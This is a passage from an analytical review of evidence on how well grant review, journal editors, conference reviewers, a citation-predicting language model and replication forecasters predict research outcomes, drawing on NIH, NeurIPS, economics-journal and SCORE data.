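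Clancy refers his readers to Li and Agha's reply in the comments on the reanalysis. Li and Agha had already acknowledged in their original paper that their results did not show NIH review to be better than other ways of allocating money, and that they had not accounted for the resources review uses, above all reviewers' time. This lack of evidence led Fang and colleagues to suggest that reviewers could simply identify the top 20% of applications and let chance or the agency's priorities decide among them.

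NIH's proposal of August 2026 moves partly in that direction. It would label the best quarter of applications "most competitive" without telling applicants or staff where an application ranked within that quarter. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that scores too imprecise to separate similar applications may still distinguish the top of a group from the bottom. Li and Agha's results support this objection, because the proposed category would merge the scores that predicted most. If near-certain funding now stops around the 4th percentile, many of the hardest decisions also fall among or near those scores. Fang and colleagues described the 3rd to 20th percentiles as the critical range, but that was based on the paylines of 2016.

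### Smaller studies and the 2009 stimulus

Several studies within single institutes found no link. Danthi and colleagues (2014) followed 1,492 cardiovascular grants at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and found no consistent association between review percentile and any citation measure, as Wang recounts. Lauer and colleagues (2015) extended the work to 6,873 grants over thirty years. Percentile predicted whether a grant would produce a paper in the most-cited tenth with an AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

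Small samples explain some null results. Detecting a correlation of 0.09 with 80% power takes about 970 grants, so an analysis of some 400 renewals at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences was probably too small to detect it. The study of 1,492 grants was large enough that it should usually have detected a correlation of that size.

The outcome measure may be a better explanation for the 2014 study's result. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, point out that the study divided citations by dollars spent. Suppose a well-scored project receives $1.5 million and gathers 300 citations, while a worse-scored one receives $1 million and gathers 200. The first has more citations, but both have 200 per million dollars. Lindner and Nakamura found that NIH cuts budgets more when scores are poor, and larger grants seem to bring diminishing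 returns, so dividing by dollars can hide a real link between scores and citations. Gallo and Glisson report that Lauer and colleagues found a moderate correlation once they stopped dividing by budget, though Gallo and Glisson use "moderate" generously, applying it also to Li and Agha's result. Citations per dollar may still be the right measure for a funder with a fixed budget, which has less use for a score that predicts only which projects will be large and productive.

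NIH used about $1.7 billion from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, a stimulus law, to fund projects below the payline that it would otherwise have turned down. This gave researchers a rare chance to see how such projects perform. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), whose results Clancy summarises, compared them with normally funded projects. The normally funded projects produced 13% more publications. The most-cited paper from a stimulus project had 7% fewer citations than the most-cited paper from a normally funded one. A normally funded project had a 7% chance of producing one of the top 5% of papers in the sample, compared with 4% for a stimulus project.

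These gaps are modest for a comparison between all the grants above the line, including the panels' favourites, and a batch entirely below it. Part of the difference may also be due to funding. Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared 165 stimulus grants at the heart institute with 458 grants that had met the payline. The stimulus grants were shorter and smaller, and their citation impact per million dollars did not differ significantly from that of the others. Wang notes that this does not show the two groups were equal, because a comparison of this size could miss a real difference.

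### Are funded grants a fair test?

Lindner and Nakamura, who both worked at the NIH centre that organises most of the reviews, argue that none of these correlations is a valid test of peer review. Besides the hand-picked awards and revised projects described earlier, they point to the narrow range of scores, since 97% of the grants in their data had percentiles of 30 or better. They also distrust citations because even findings with more than 1,000 citations often fail to hold up.

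The narrow range of scores makes panels look worse at predicting output than they are. If percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the relation were linear throughout, the standard correction would raise the correlation from 0.09 to about 0.26. That figure is a guess about applications nobody observed. Li and Agha found that the relation flattened as scores got worse, which would make 0.26 too high. It may be too low if applications with serious flaws would have produced nothing.

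Hand-picking also makes panels look less accurate, because it fills the bottom of the funded range with unusually good projects. Li and Agha partly addressed this by checking applications scored at the 15th percentile or better. NIH funded almost 93% of those, so staff had little room to choose, and the link between scores and citations was stronger. Revisions after review probably also make panels look less accurate, since the projects with the worst scores had the most to correct.

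Citations are an imperfect measure of research quality, so they could understate or overstate how well review scores predict it. Noise in citation counts weakens their correlation with scores. But if reviewers and the scientists who later cite the work both favor striking results, scores will predict citations better than they predict truth or usefulness.

Lindner and Nakamura are right that a correlation of 0.09 among funded grants does not measure how well peer review works as a whole, since peer review also turns away the weakest applications. Their objection is less persuasive when a funder has already set aside the weaker applications and wants to know how much differences in score matter among the strong ones. The correlation among funded grants is relevant to that choice, and in these data higher scores predict later output only weakly.

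### Other outcomes and unfunded applicants

Gallo and Glisson collected 48 studies that compared review decisions or scores with some external measure. Of the 34 studies that included unfunded applicants or projects, 31 (91%) found at least some predictive validity, as did 10 (71%) of the 14 that covered only funded ones. Of the four funded-only studies that found none, two used citations per dollar, one was the reanalysis by Fang and colleagues, and one covered only 40 grants.

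The 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a study counts as a success in this tally if it finds any link, however small, and funding itself can create one. Several of the studies show how large that effect might be. NIH compared applicants for its early-career awards who had received similar scores, and 56% of those who won later obtained further NIH funding, against 43% of those who did not. At the Doris Duke Charitable Foundation, 62% of award winners later won an R01, against 42% of applicants whom reviewers had ranked highly but the foundation had not funded. Since reviewers had rated the funded and unfunded applicants about equally, the gaps probably reflect the effect of the award itself.

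Review scores also predicted success only weakly in a study of 69 homeland defence technologies, which the researchers judged by licences, investment, product launches and a senior manager's assessment. Decullier and colleagues (2014) followed clinical projects that an agency had funded and others that it had rejected. Funded projects were much more likely to start, but once a project had started, funding made no difference to whether its team finished it or published the results. This may mean that the agency had little ability to predict which projects would succeed, or that the rejected projects that started were the best of those rejected, since they had presumably persuaded someone else to pay.

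Gallo and Glisson also reanalysed 227 grants from a biomedical programme, each worth about $1 million over four years, and found that a third had produced no publications. These grants had a median score of 1.9 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, compared with 1.7 for the rest. When the grants were grouped by score, the score explained 23% of the variation in the share that produced no publications, or 58% without one outlier. Averaging many grants at each score level removes most of the luck that affects individual projects and can make a weak relationship look strong, so these percentages are not comparable with the 0.78% in the NIH data.

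Guthrie and colleagues (2018) reviewed 105 studies and, according to Wang, concluded that grant peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance. This is consistent with Gallo and Glisson's tally, because even a weak predictor can show "some" validity in most tests.

There is little direct evidence on rejected grant applications. In September 2026, Wang found that the available releases of individual reviewers' scores for unfunded applications were small and contained no outcomes. Scores were linked to citations among the rejected conference papers Wang studied, which suggests that scores also help predict outcomes below the cut-off. But unlike grant reviewers, paper reviewers can see the results of the research.

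### Novel and risky proposals

Guthrie and colleagues considered bias against innovative work the best-documented effect of grant review. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied NIH renewals, in which an investigator asks for more money to continue a funded project. According to Wang, panels appear to penalise investigators who changed direction. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that evaluators gave lower marks to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise. Bromham and colleagues (2016) found that projects combining more distant disciplines were less likely to win funding. Group discussion may add to the bias against innovative work because one reviewer's negative information tends to carry disproportionate weight.

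Low scores for novel projects can be accurate predictions. Suppose 100 conventional projects would receive 200 citations each, while among 100 novel projects, 95 would receive 50 each and five would receive 2,000 each. The novel projects would average 147.5 citations, so a panel trying to predict the typical result would be right to score them lower, and its scores would correlate better with citations as a result. A funder looking for breakthroughs should still prefer the novel projects. Showing that a panel's predictions are biased would require evidence that novel projects do better than their scores imply, but nobody has the outcomes of rejected projects.

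Li and Agha thought their results were evidence against the claim that review panels avoid risky research, because scores predicted the most-cited 0.1% of papers better than they predicted citations in general. Among the grants NIH funded, panels did favour some that led to very highly cited papers. But the results don't show how many such projects the panels rejected, and a highly cited paper need not come from a risky plan.

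If reviewers do treat uncertainty as a defect, changing the scoring form may not be the most effective fix. According to Wang, the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work comes from a scheme described by Azoulay and colleagues in 2011, which tolerated failure over a long period.

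## Editorial decisions and later citations

Journal referees judge finished research, and a paper that one journal rejects can still appear in another and collect citations. Researchers can therefore see outcomes for both accepted and rejected work, which is rarely possible with grants.

Citation counts for accepted and rejected papers are not directly comparable. A prominent journal brings a paper more readers, so an accepted paper may gather more citations than an equally good rejected one. Authors also revise papers after a rejection, so other scientists may cite a better version than the one the referees read.

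Comparing a rejected manuscript with other papers in the journal that eventually published it helps allow for the journal's readership. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts received only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in their new journal, averaged across the journals that had rejected them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* describes a similar gap at a journal of social simulation. The journal's own articles averaged 34.4 citations, while rejected manuscripts that later appeared elsewhere averaged 13.7, even though 57% of the rejected manuscripts had moved to journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of citations per article). On average, then, a rejection is some indication of how often other scientists will cite a paper.

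### Three medical journals

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals published 62 of them. Editors rejected more than 700 without consulting referees (desk rejection). Other journals eventually published 757 of the rejected manuscripts.

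*Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (Physics Today, 2014) reports that the accepted papers gathered the most citations on average, followed by those rejected after review and then the desk rejections. Neither rejected group had the benefit of appearing in these three journals, so the gap between them suggests that editors learned something useful from a quick reading. The referees' scores were less informative. Clancy reports that among 89 papers rejected after review, higher scores were only weakly correlated with more citations. Among 40 accepted papers, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance, though a sample that small can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.43.

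The study became known for a different result, that the three journals had rejected all 14 of the papers that became most cited, 12 of them at the desk. These 14 papers were chosen by their outcome, however, and the journals accepted fewer than 8% of the manuscripts that were eventually published anywhere. Editors choosing at random at that rate would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. If future hits had been twice as likely as the average paper to be accepted, the journals would still have missed all of them about 10% of the time, and if three times as likely, under 3% of the time. The result is therefore evidence against a strong ability to spot hits, but it is compatible with a modest ability or none. The 12 desk rejections are also close to the 10 expected from the editors' overall rate of desk rejection. Fewer than 2% of the rejected papers that other journals published were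 among the 14, so any given rejection was very unlikely to be of a future hit.

Some of these rejections may have been deliberate. Fiona Godlee, then editor-in-chief of the *BMJ*, said that the journal based its decisions mostly on relevance to readers and might reject an excellent biotechnology study because it fell outside its clinical focus. Other rejections may depend on which editor handles the paper. *Desk Rejection Decisions* reports that three co-editors of a public health journal had initial rejection rates of 47%, 60% and 80%, and traces their disagreements mainly to "soft" criteria such as novelty.

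### Four economics journals

*What do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2017) covers about 30,000 submissions to four leading journals, including the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Economists usually circulate drafts, and Google Scholar counts citations to those drafts, so even a paper that no journal publishes can have a citation count.

Referees chose one of seven recommendations, from "definitely reject" to "accept". Among papers with two referees, those with two "reject" recommendations typically had about 6 citations, those with one "reject" and one "strong revise and resubmit" had about 12, and those with two "strong revise and resubmit" recommendations had about 30. These figures are averages converted back from a scale similar to a logarithm. The two referees often disagreed, with a correlation of only about 0.25 between their recommendations, but the average of the two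 was a useful predictor of citations.

When Card and DellaVigna controlled for the authors' recent publications, the number of authors and the field, the link between referees' recommendations and citations weakened by only about 15%, so most of it did not come from the authors' reputations. But among papers with the same recommendations, those by authors with four or five recent publications in major journals received about 2.3 times as many citations as those by authors with none.

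Editors followed the referees closely. They almost never invited a revision after two negative recommendations, but did so about 25% of the time after two "weak revise and resubmits" and at least 80% of the time after two "revise and resubmits". They weighted each recommendation nearly in proportion to how well it predicted citations, as one would expect if they were trying to publish the papers that would be cited most. But they gave the authors' record only about a fifth of the weight that this goal would require.

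That could mean that journals set a higher bar for established authors, or that established authors get more citations than their papers deserve. Card and DellaVigna showed economists pairs of published papers in their own field, one by prolific authors and one by authors with few publications, and asked what the ratio of citations should be. The economists' preferred ratio was only 2% below the actual one, with a standard error of 5%, which suggests that the journals set a higher bar. But the economists had seen the real citation counts before answering and may have anchored on them.

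Editors also read the papers themselves. Card and DellaVigna treated an editor's private impression as the sum of two parts:

impression = what the referees and the authors' record missed + noise

Among papers with the same recommendations and the same kind of authors, those that editors invited for revision later received more citations than those they rejected, which suggests that the editors' private impressions were not all noise. From the size of the gap, Card and DellaVigna estimated that these impressions correlated at about 0.2 with later citations. On this model, about 4% of the variance in the impressions was information and the rest was noise. Both figures may be too high, because most invited papers went on to appear in the journal, which could itself have brought them citations.

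To separate a paper's quality from the effect of publication, Card and DellaVigna compared papers on the same side of a decision. Papers that editors sent to referees and then rejected had about 80% more citations than desk-rejected papers, although the journal published neither. Among papers that editors invited for revision, those with unanimous support from referees had more citations than those with split recommendations. Clancy adds that rejected papers with better reports also received more citations. Publication in the journal can't explain these gaps, so the recommendations must help predict later citations.

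Their data also show how much editors gain from desk rejection. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* sent 40% of its submissions to referees, and those papers averaged the 65th percentile for citations among that year's submissions. Random selection would have averaged the 50th percentile and perfect selection the 80th, so the editors achieved half of the possible gain. The *Journal of the European Economic Association* sent about 65% of its submissions to referees, and those papers averaged the 53rd percentile. Perfect selection would have averaged 67.5, so its editors achieved about a sixth of the possible gain.

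### Referees with other aims

Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016) found no significant relationship between reviewers' scores and citations for 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. After reading a sample of the reviews, they concluded that the reviewers had not been trying to forecast impact. Clancy recounts that none of these reviews mentioned how often a paper might be cited. Only about 20% of the positive comments and 6% of the negative ones concerned the choice of topic, which probably affects how many people will cite a paper. Most comments gave a general impression, assessed the argument or raised a specific criticism.

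This explanation is plausible, but the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. If the true correlation among published articles was 0.1, a sample of 167 had about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The sample also excluded all manuscripts the journal had rejected, which would have narrowed the range of scores.

### The 2014 NeurIPS experiment

In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested the consistency of its reviewing. The programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, assigned about 10% of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, and described the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, one committee would have accepted 43 and the other 44, but they agreed on only 22. About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been different with another committee, compared with about three quarters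 if decisions had been random.

The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. To see where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as a sum:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After adjusting for leniency, about half of the variation in a score was particular to the reviewer.

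This even split implies a correlation of about 0.50 between two individual reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence took that as the expected correlation between committees, close to the 0.55 they observed. But each committee averaged at least three reviewers, and by the averaging formula for reliability, two such averages should have correlated at about 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between committees implies a reliability of only about 0.29 for a single reviewer, similar to the most consistent of the Norwegian funders. This may be lower than the model's 0.50 because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other when they discussed a paper, so the model's estimate of quality included some of the committee's shared opinion. A reviewer's own opinion may therefore account for more than half of a score.

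Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the papers' average scores with the logarithm of their citation counts. The correlation was 0.05 (standard error 0.05) for the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 (standard error 0.04) for the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced. They concluded that the conference was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Range restriction explains part of this contrast. The accepted papers were about the top quarter of submissions. If scores were normally distributed and the conference had accepted strictly by score, the standard deviation of scores would have been 49% as large among accepted papers as among all submissions, and 73% as large among rejected ones. If the relationship between scores and citations was also equally strong at every score level, the formula for range restriction implies that a correlation of 0.22 among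 rejected papers corresponds to about 0.29 across all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers.

That accounts for 0.07 of the 0.17 difference between the two groups. The remaining gap, between the expected 0.15 and the observed 0.05, is about 1.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that scores were less informative among the best papers.

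The chairs did not accept papers strictly by score, so accepted papers' scores were probably more spread out than this calculation assumes, and range restriction would then explain less. But papers accepted with mediocre scores presumably had other merits, which would weaken the correlation among accepted papers even if reviewers could judge them well. If most of the 584 untraced papers had poor scores and few citations, the correlation among all rejected papers was higher than 0.22.

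Reviewers also answered yes or no to whether a paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, the average answer correlated with citations at 0.16, compared with 0.05 for the main score. This fits Teplitskiy and Bakanic's explanation, since reviewers predicted citations somewhat better when the form asked them about impact. Their stated confidence in their own reviews had a stronger correlation with citations, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations. Topic popularity could also explain the correlation, because a popular topic has more reviewers who know it well and more researchers who might cite the paper. The comparison slightly favours the impact answers and confidence ratings, because the conference selected papers mainly on the main score and so narrowed that score's range the most.

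### Harsh reviews of accepted papers

*Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what reviewers wrote instead of how they scored. The researchers used a language model to split the reviews of 8,000 papers, published in *Nature Communications* between 2017 and 2024, into separate comments. The model rated each comment from 1 to 10 for the severity of the problem, the quality of the comment, how constructive it was, and how much work the paper's authors did in response.

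Papers with harsher reviews had slightly more citations after three years. Controlling for team size, seniority, number of reviewers and year, each extra point of average severity was associated with about 4% more citations, each point of comment quality with 5%, and each point of revision work with 10%. There was no clear association between how constructive the comments were and citations. Criticism of a paper's novelty or central concepts was among the factors most strongly associated with citations.

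The sample contains only accepted papers, so the results don't show that an editor should treat harsh reviews as a good sign. If the journal accepts papers whose importance outweighs their flaws, the accepted papers with the most serious flaws will tend to be the most important. Severe criticism can therefore go with more citations among accepted papers even if it predicts fewer citations among all submissions. Another possible explanation for the result on revision work is that the extra experiments and analyses improved the papers.

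### A model trained to predict citations

One could train a model on the outcome itself instead of on reviewers' judgments. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, to imitate reviews of 16,861 machine-learning papers. It then rewarded the model for giving ratings that matched later citations to 5,567 accepted papers. The target rating was the number of citations divided by five, capped at 10, and the model received a bonus for rating a paper 7 or more if it had over 150 citations.

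They tested the model mainly on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. The table gives rank correlations with citations.

| Papers in the test | Reviewers' average rating | ReviewGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 most-cited of the 2,365 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| All 2,365 | – | 0.61 |
| A random fifth of the 2,365 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Those from 2024–2025 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
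| Those first public after June 2024 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

Rasool and colleagues obtained the highest correlation in the abstract, 0.78, after excluding papers with roughly six citations or fewer. Narrowing the range of outcomes usually lowers a correlation, but this exclusion raised it because the order of papers with so few citations is largely a matter of luck. An editor cannot make the same exclusion, because nobody knows at submission which papers will be among the most cited. The correlation of 0.61 is closer to what an editor would need, although it covers only the 23% of rejected papers that Rasool and colleagues could match to a later publication.

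Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. A random fifth of the papers should give nearly the same correlation as the whole set, but it gave 0.79 instead of 0.61, a difference far too large to be chance with 473 papers. The reviewers' correlation of 0.49 is also puzzling. When Rasool and colleagues sorted the 1,000 papers into ten groups by citations, the average human rating was 5.32 in the most-cited group and 5.06 in the least-cited, with no steady trend in between. If ratings of individual papers had a standard deviation of about one point, these averages would imply a correlation of roughly 0.05.

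The model also had the benefit of hindsight because it was trained on citation counts collected in December 2025 and could learn which topics had become popular since the reviewers wrote their reports. Older papers have also had longer to gather citations, and a simple predictor that used only the year and the conference reached a correlation of 0.31. That alone does not explain the model's success, since its ratings still correlated at 0.62 with citations relative to other papers from the same field and year. A fair comparison with reviewers would require training the model only on information available at the time of submission and then waiting for the results.

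In a smaller test that was closer to an editor's decision, Rasool and colleagues took 91 other rejected papers, 20 of which had reached 29 citations, and asked which nine an editor should reconsider. Three of the model's nine choices were among the 20, compared with one of the reviewers' top nine. Random choice would have found about two. Nine papers are too few to rank the methods, but the model's advantage here is much less impressive than a correlation of 0.78 suggests.

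### Citations as a measure of a paper's worth

All these studies judge editors and reviewers by citations, which depend on much besides a paper's quality. In Card and DellaVigna's data, papers in theory and econometrics received the fewest citations, and papers in international and experimental economics received the most. Papers with three authors had about 27% more citations than papers with one, but the advantage nearly disappeared when Card and DellaVigna counted only citations to published papers from other published work. An editor who ignored the number of authors would predict Google Scholar citations slightly less accurately, but would not necessarily choose worse papers.

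Citations also measure only one kind of use. The most-cited papers in science tend to describe widely used methods rather than major discoveries. A clinical paper can change how doctors treat patients even if those doctors never write a paper that cites it. Cortes and Lawrence note that citation counts do not capture a paper's use in industry, public policy or education. A medical editor who chooses papers for practising doctors may therefore make good decisions that look poor in a citation study.

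Citation counts are also noisy, but Clancy thinks reviews are imprecise too, because other research finds stronger relationships with citation counts. The NeurIPS data support this view, since the same citation counts correlated at 0.05 with reviewers' main scores but at 0.25 with their confidence.

Citations would become a worse measure if editors began to select for them. Rasool and colleagues warn that authors could rewrite titles and abstracts to raise their predicted scores. They also warn that papers with low predictions could lose visibility and then citations, making the predictions come true. They advise against using their model to accept or reject papers.

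A citation count does not show whether a paper's findings are correct. Daniele Fanelli, who studies publication bias, suggested that researchers could instead review published papers again, or check whether the results replicated or led to treatments. He conceded that this would be a lot of work.

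## Forecasts of which findings will replicate

Replications test expert judgment more cleanly than citation counts do. Organisers define success before anyone collects the new data, and the result often arrives within months. The forecasts have little effect on that result, because the replication team follows a preregistered plan. Replicators also choose findings largely by feasibility, so findings that experts doubted get tested too, and range restriction is less of a problem than with grants.

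Forecasters usually see the original paper and the plan for the replication. They judge published work and also predict the result of a study that nobody has run yet.

### What counts as success

In most projects, a replication counts as successful if it finds an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect.) *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) applied this criterion to 164 papers from 54 journals, and 49% replicated. Across this and 12 other criteria, the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

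The highest replication rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to fall inside the replication's confidence interval. The median effect, as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. If a large replication of a finding with an original effect of 0.25 finds 0.10, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.15, it counts as a success by the usual criterion but a failure by the confidence-interval criterion. Whether a forecaster who gave that finding a 70% chance of replicating looks right therefore depends on which criterion the organisers chose.

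### Surveys, markets and structured groups

The simplest way to collect forecasts is a survey. Each participant states a probability that the finding will replicate, and the organisers average the answers.

In a prediction market, participants instead trade contracts that pay one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it does not. With only a few dozen traders, a buyer could wait days for a seller, so organisers use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, describe four projects that used the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders have bought q more "will replicate" contracts than "will not replicate" contracts, the price of a "will replicate" contract is

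price = 1 / (1 + e^(−q/b))

where b is a number that the organisers choose. The larger b is, the less each purchase moves the price.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50. A trader who thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating buys contracts until the price reaches 0.70, which takes 84.7 contracts. Because the price rises as she buys, she pays 51.1 tokens, or about 0.60 per contract. She gains 33.6 tokens if the finding replicates and loses 51.1 if it fails. She therefore expects a profit of 0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1, or 8.2 tokens. If she kept buying until the price reached 0.80, her expected profit would fall to 5.4. Her expected profit is highest when she moves the price to her own probability.

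The organisers cover the market maker's losses, which in this example cannot exceed 69 tokens (b × ln 2). This subsidy rewards traders for their information. Traders who are short of tokens or dislike risk will stop trading before the price reaches their own estimate, so the final price only approximates the group's probability.

The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, uses structured discussion. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes the procedure, called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

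1. Participants join a group of four to six. Each reads the claim, its main statistics and the paper.
2. Each participant privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the probability of replication, and writes down reasons. Asking for the bounds first encourages people to think of reasons on both sides.
3. The platform shows everyone the group's estimates and reasons without names, and the members discuss them in a chat.
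4. Each participant privately gives a second set of estimates, which may be the same as the first.
5. The organisers combine the second-round estimates into one number. The project's published dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, includes results from 38 different formulas for doing this.

Markets are harder to run when organisers can afford to replicate only a few of the claims. In the COVID-19 study, the market team cancelled contracts on claims that nobody replicated and raised the payoffs on the rest, so that traders still had a reason to bet honestly. The team paid survey participants by a method that estimates each person's accuracy from other people's forecasts, without waiting for outcomes.

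### The early markets

Researchers ran the first replication markets in 2012 and 2014, alongside a large project that repeated psychology experiments. Three more projects followed, and Gordon and colleagues pooled the data from all four. They counted a forecast as correct if the market price or average survey answer was at least 0.50 and the finding replicated, or if it was below 0.50 and the finding did not replicate.

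| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct | Rank correlation of price with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 0.42 |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 0.30 |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 0.76 |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 0.84 |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 0.57 |

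Someone who predicted that every economics finding would replicate would also have been right 61% of the time. Across all 103 findings, always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time, so 73% is a substantial improvement. The ordinary correlation between price and outcome was 0.58 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.70), far stronger than the correlations of about 0.1 between grant scores and citations.

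Forecasters were too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of findings would replicate, but only 49% did. As a result, low prices predicted failure more reliably than high prices predicted success. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 0.50 replicated, while 25 of the other 72 failed.

Some of those 25 failures may have occurred because the replications' samples were too small to detect a real effect. The first psychology project and the economics project used samples large enough to have about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. If the true effect was half that size, the chance fell to about 37%. The *Nature* and *Science* project allowed for smaller effects by collecting more data whenever a first attempt failed. Its forecasts were also the most accurate, though with only 21 findings that could be a coincidence.

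Markets did slightly better than surveys, but the case for paying for a market is weak. Markets were correct for 73% of findings and surveys for 66%, a difference that Gordon and colleagues found was well within chance. The market's average absolute error was significantly lower, at 0.38 against 0.42, but this measure favours extreme forecasts. Someone who believes that a finding has a 70% chance of replicating can expect a smaller absolute error by saying 100%. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages. Using the share of survey participants who thought a finding would replicate, which also gives more extreme numbers, cut the survey's error to 0.39. Participants had also completed the survey before they traded, so market prices could reflect anything they learned in between.

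### Preprints and classic findings

The COVID-19 study tested forecasters on less settled research, using 100 claims from social science preprints (papers posted before peer review) that appeared early in the pandemic. It compared the forecasts with the results of 29 high-powered replications. Nineteen of these succeeded, so always predicting success would have been right 66% of the time.

Using the repliCATS procedure, groups of undergraduates were right on 66% of the claims and groups of more experienced researchers on 64%. Their estimates correlated with the outcomes at 0.18 and 0.25 respectively, but with 29 claims neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. A separate team's prediction market did somewhat better, with 69% correct and a correlation of 0.41, and its survey got 72% correct with a correlation of 0.49.

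The experienced participants had taken more statistics courses, published more papers and scored much higher on a quiz about research methods, but few could have been experts on topics such as the effects of lockdown humour in Italy. The result therefore shows little benefit from general research experience, but not how well specialists would have done. Some replications also tested the original claim only loosely. In 13 of the 29, researchers analysed existing data from another source instead of collecting their own, and these data often came from a different stage of the pandemic. After discussion, the experienced groups correctly predicted the results of 72% of the replications with new data but only 54% of those with existing data.

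Experts have forecast other research less accurately, and the COVID-19 study describes two examples. In one, cancer researchers forecast whether replications of five mouse experiments would find a statistically significant effect. They were right only 30% of the time, and none of the replications succeeded. In the other, forecasts from both a market and a survey were right for just half of 22 tests of whether established social theories held in new settings.

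Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, studied forecasts about well-known findings in social psychology and decision-making. Students at the University of Hong Kong carried out the replications in 2019 and 2020. Sixteen of the 28 findings (57%) replicated, while market prices implied that 70% would and the survey implied 65%. The market and the survey each predicted 18 outcomes correctly, two more than predicting success every time would have. Prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.69), and survey averages at 0.26 (−0.12 to 0.58). The market's Brier score was 0.22, slightly better than a forecast of 50% for every finding would have scored.

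The forecasters had to predict several tests at once for eight of the findings, which may have made the task harder. The correlation between price and outcome also varied by year, from 0.08 for the first 12 findings to 0.56 for the other 16, although chance could easily produce a gap that large in such small groups.

### SCORE

The largest test comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2019. It originally aimed to give scientific claims something like a credit score. The team sampled 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from criminology to finance. Researchers repeated some of the studies, while separate teams produced human and machine predictions of the results.

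*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports people's forecasts for 3,000 papers. Participants assessed some of the papers through Replication Markets, which ran surveys and markets, and others through repliCATS. The researchers checked both sets of forecasts against 37 independent, high-powered replications.

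| Method | Median AUC (range) | Median share correct (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73% (68–76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68% (59–78%) |

The press release, Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), instead gives success rates of 76% and 78%. These are the tops of the ranges, from each method's best-performing measure, and the release seems to have attached them to the wrong methods. The medians are a better guide to how well new forecasts would do, because the best of dozens of ways to combine the same judgments will look good on 37 papers partly by luck.

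The ranges also leave out the uncertainty from having only 37 outcomes. If about half of the papers replicated, an AUC of 0.76 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.92. The gap between 73% and 68% correct is two papers. SCORE is therefore evidence that people can forecast replications better than chance, but it can't show whether markets or discussion groups forecast them better.

An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 if half of the papers replicated. That is close to the market correlations in the COVID-19 study (0.41) and for the classic findings (0.43), and lower than the 0.58 from the early markets. Each of the three newer figures is based on fewer than 40 outcomes, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the correlation for future forecasts of this kind is probably closer to 0.45 than to 0.58.

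### How much a p-value can do

Forecasters may get much of their accuracy from numbers printed in the paper. If a study has p = 0.05 and its estimate of the effect is exactly right, an identical repeat has a 50% chance of reaching significance again. At p = 0.005, the chance is about 80%. Lower p-values should therefore predict successful replication, and a forecaster can use them without understanding the research.

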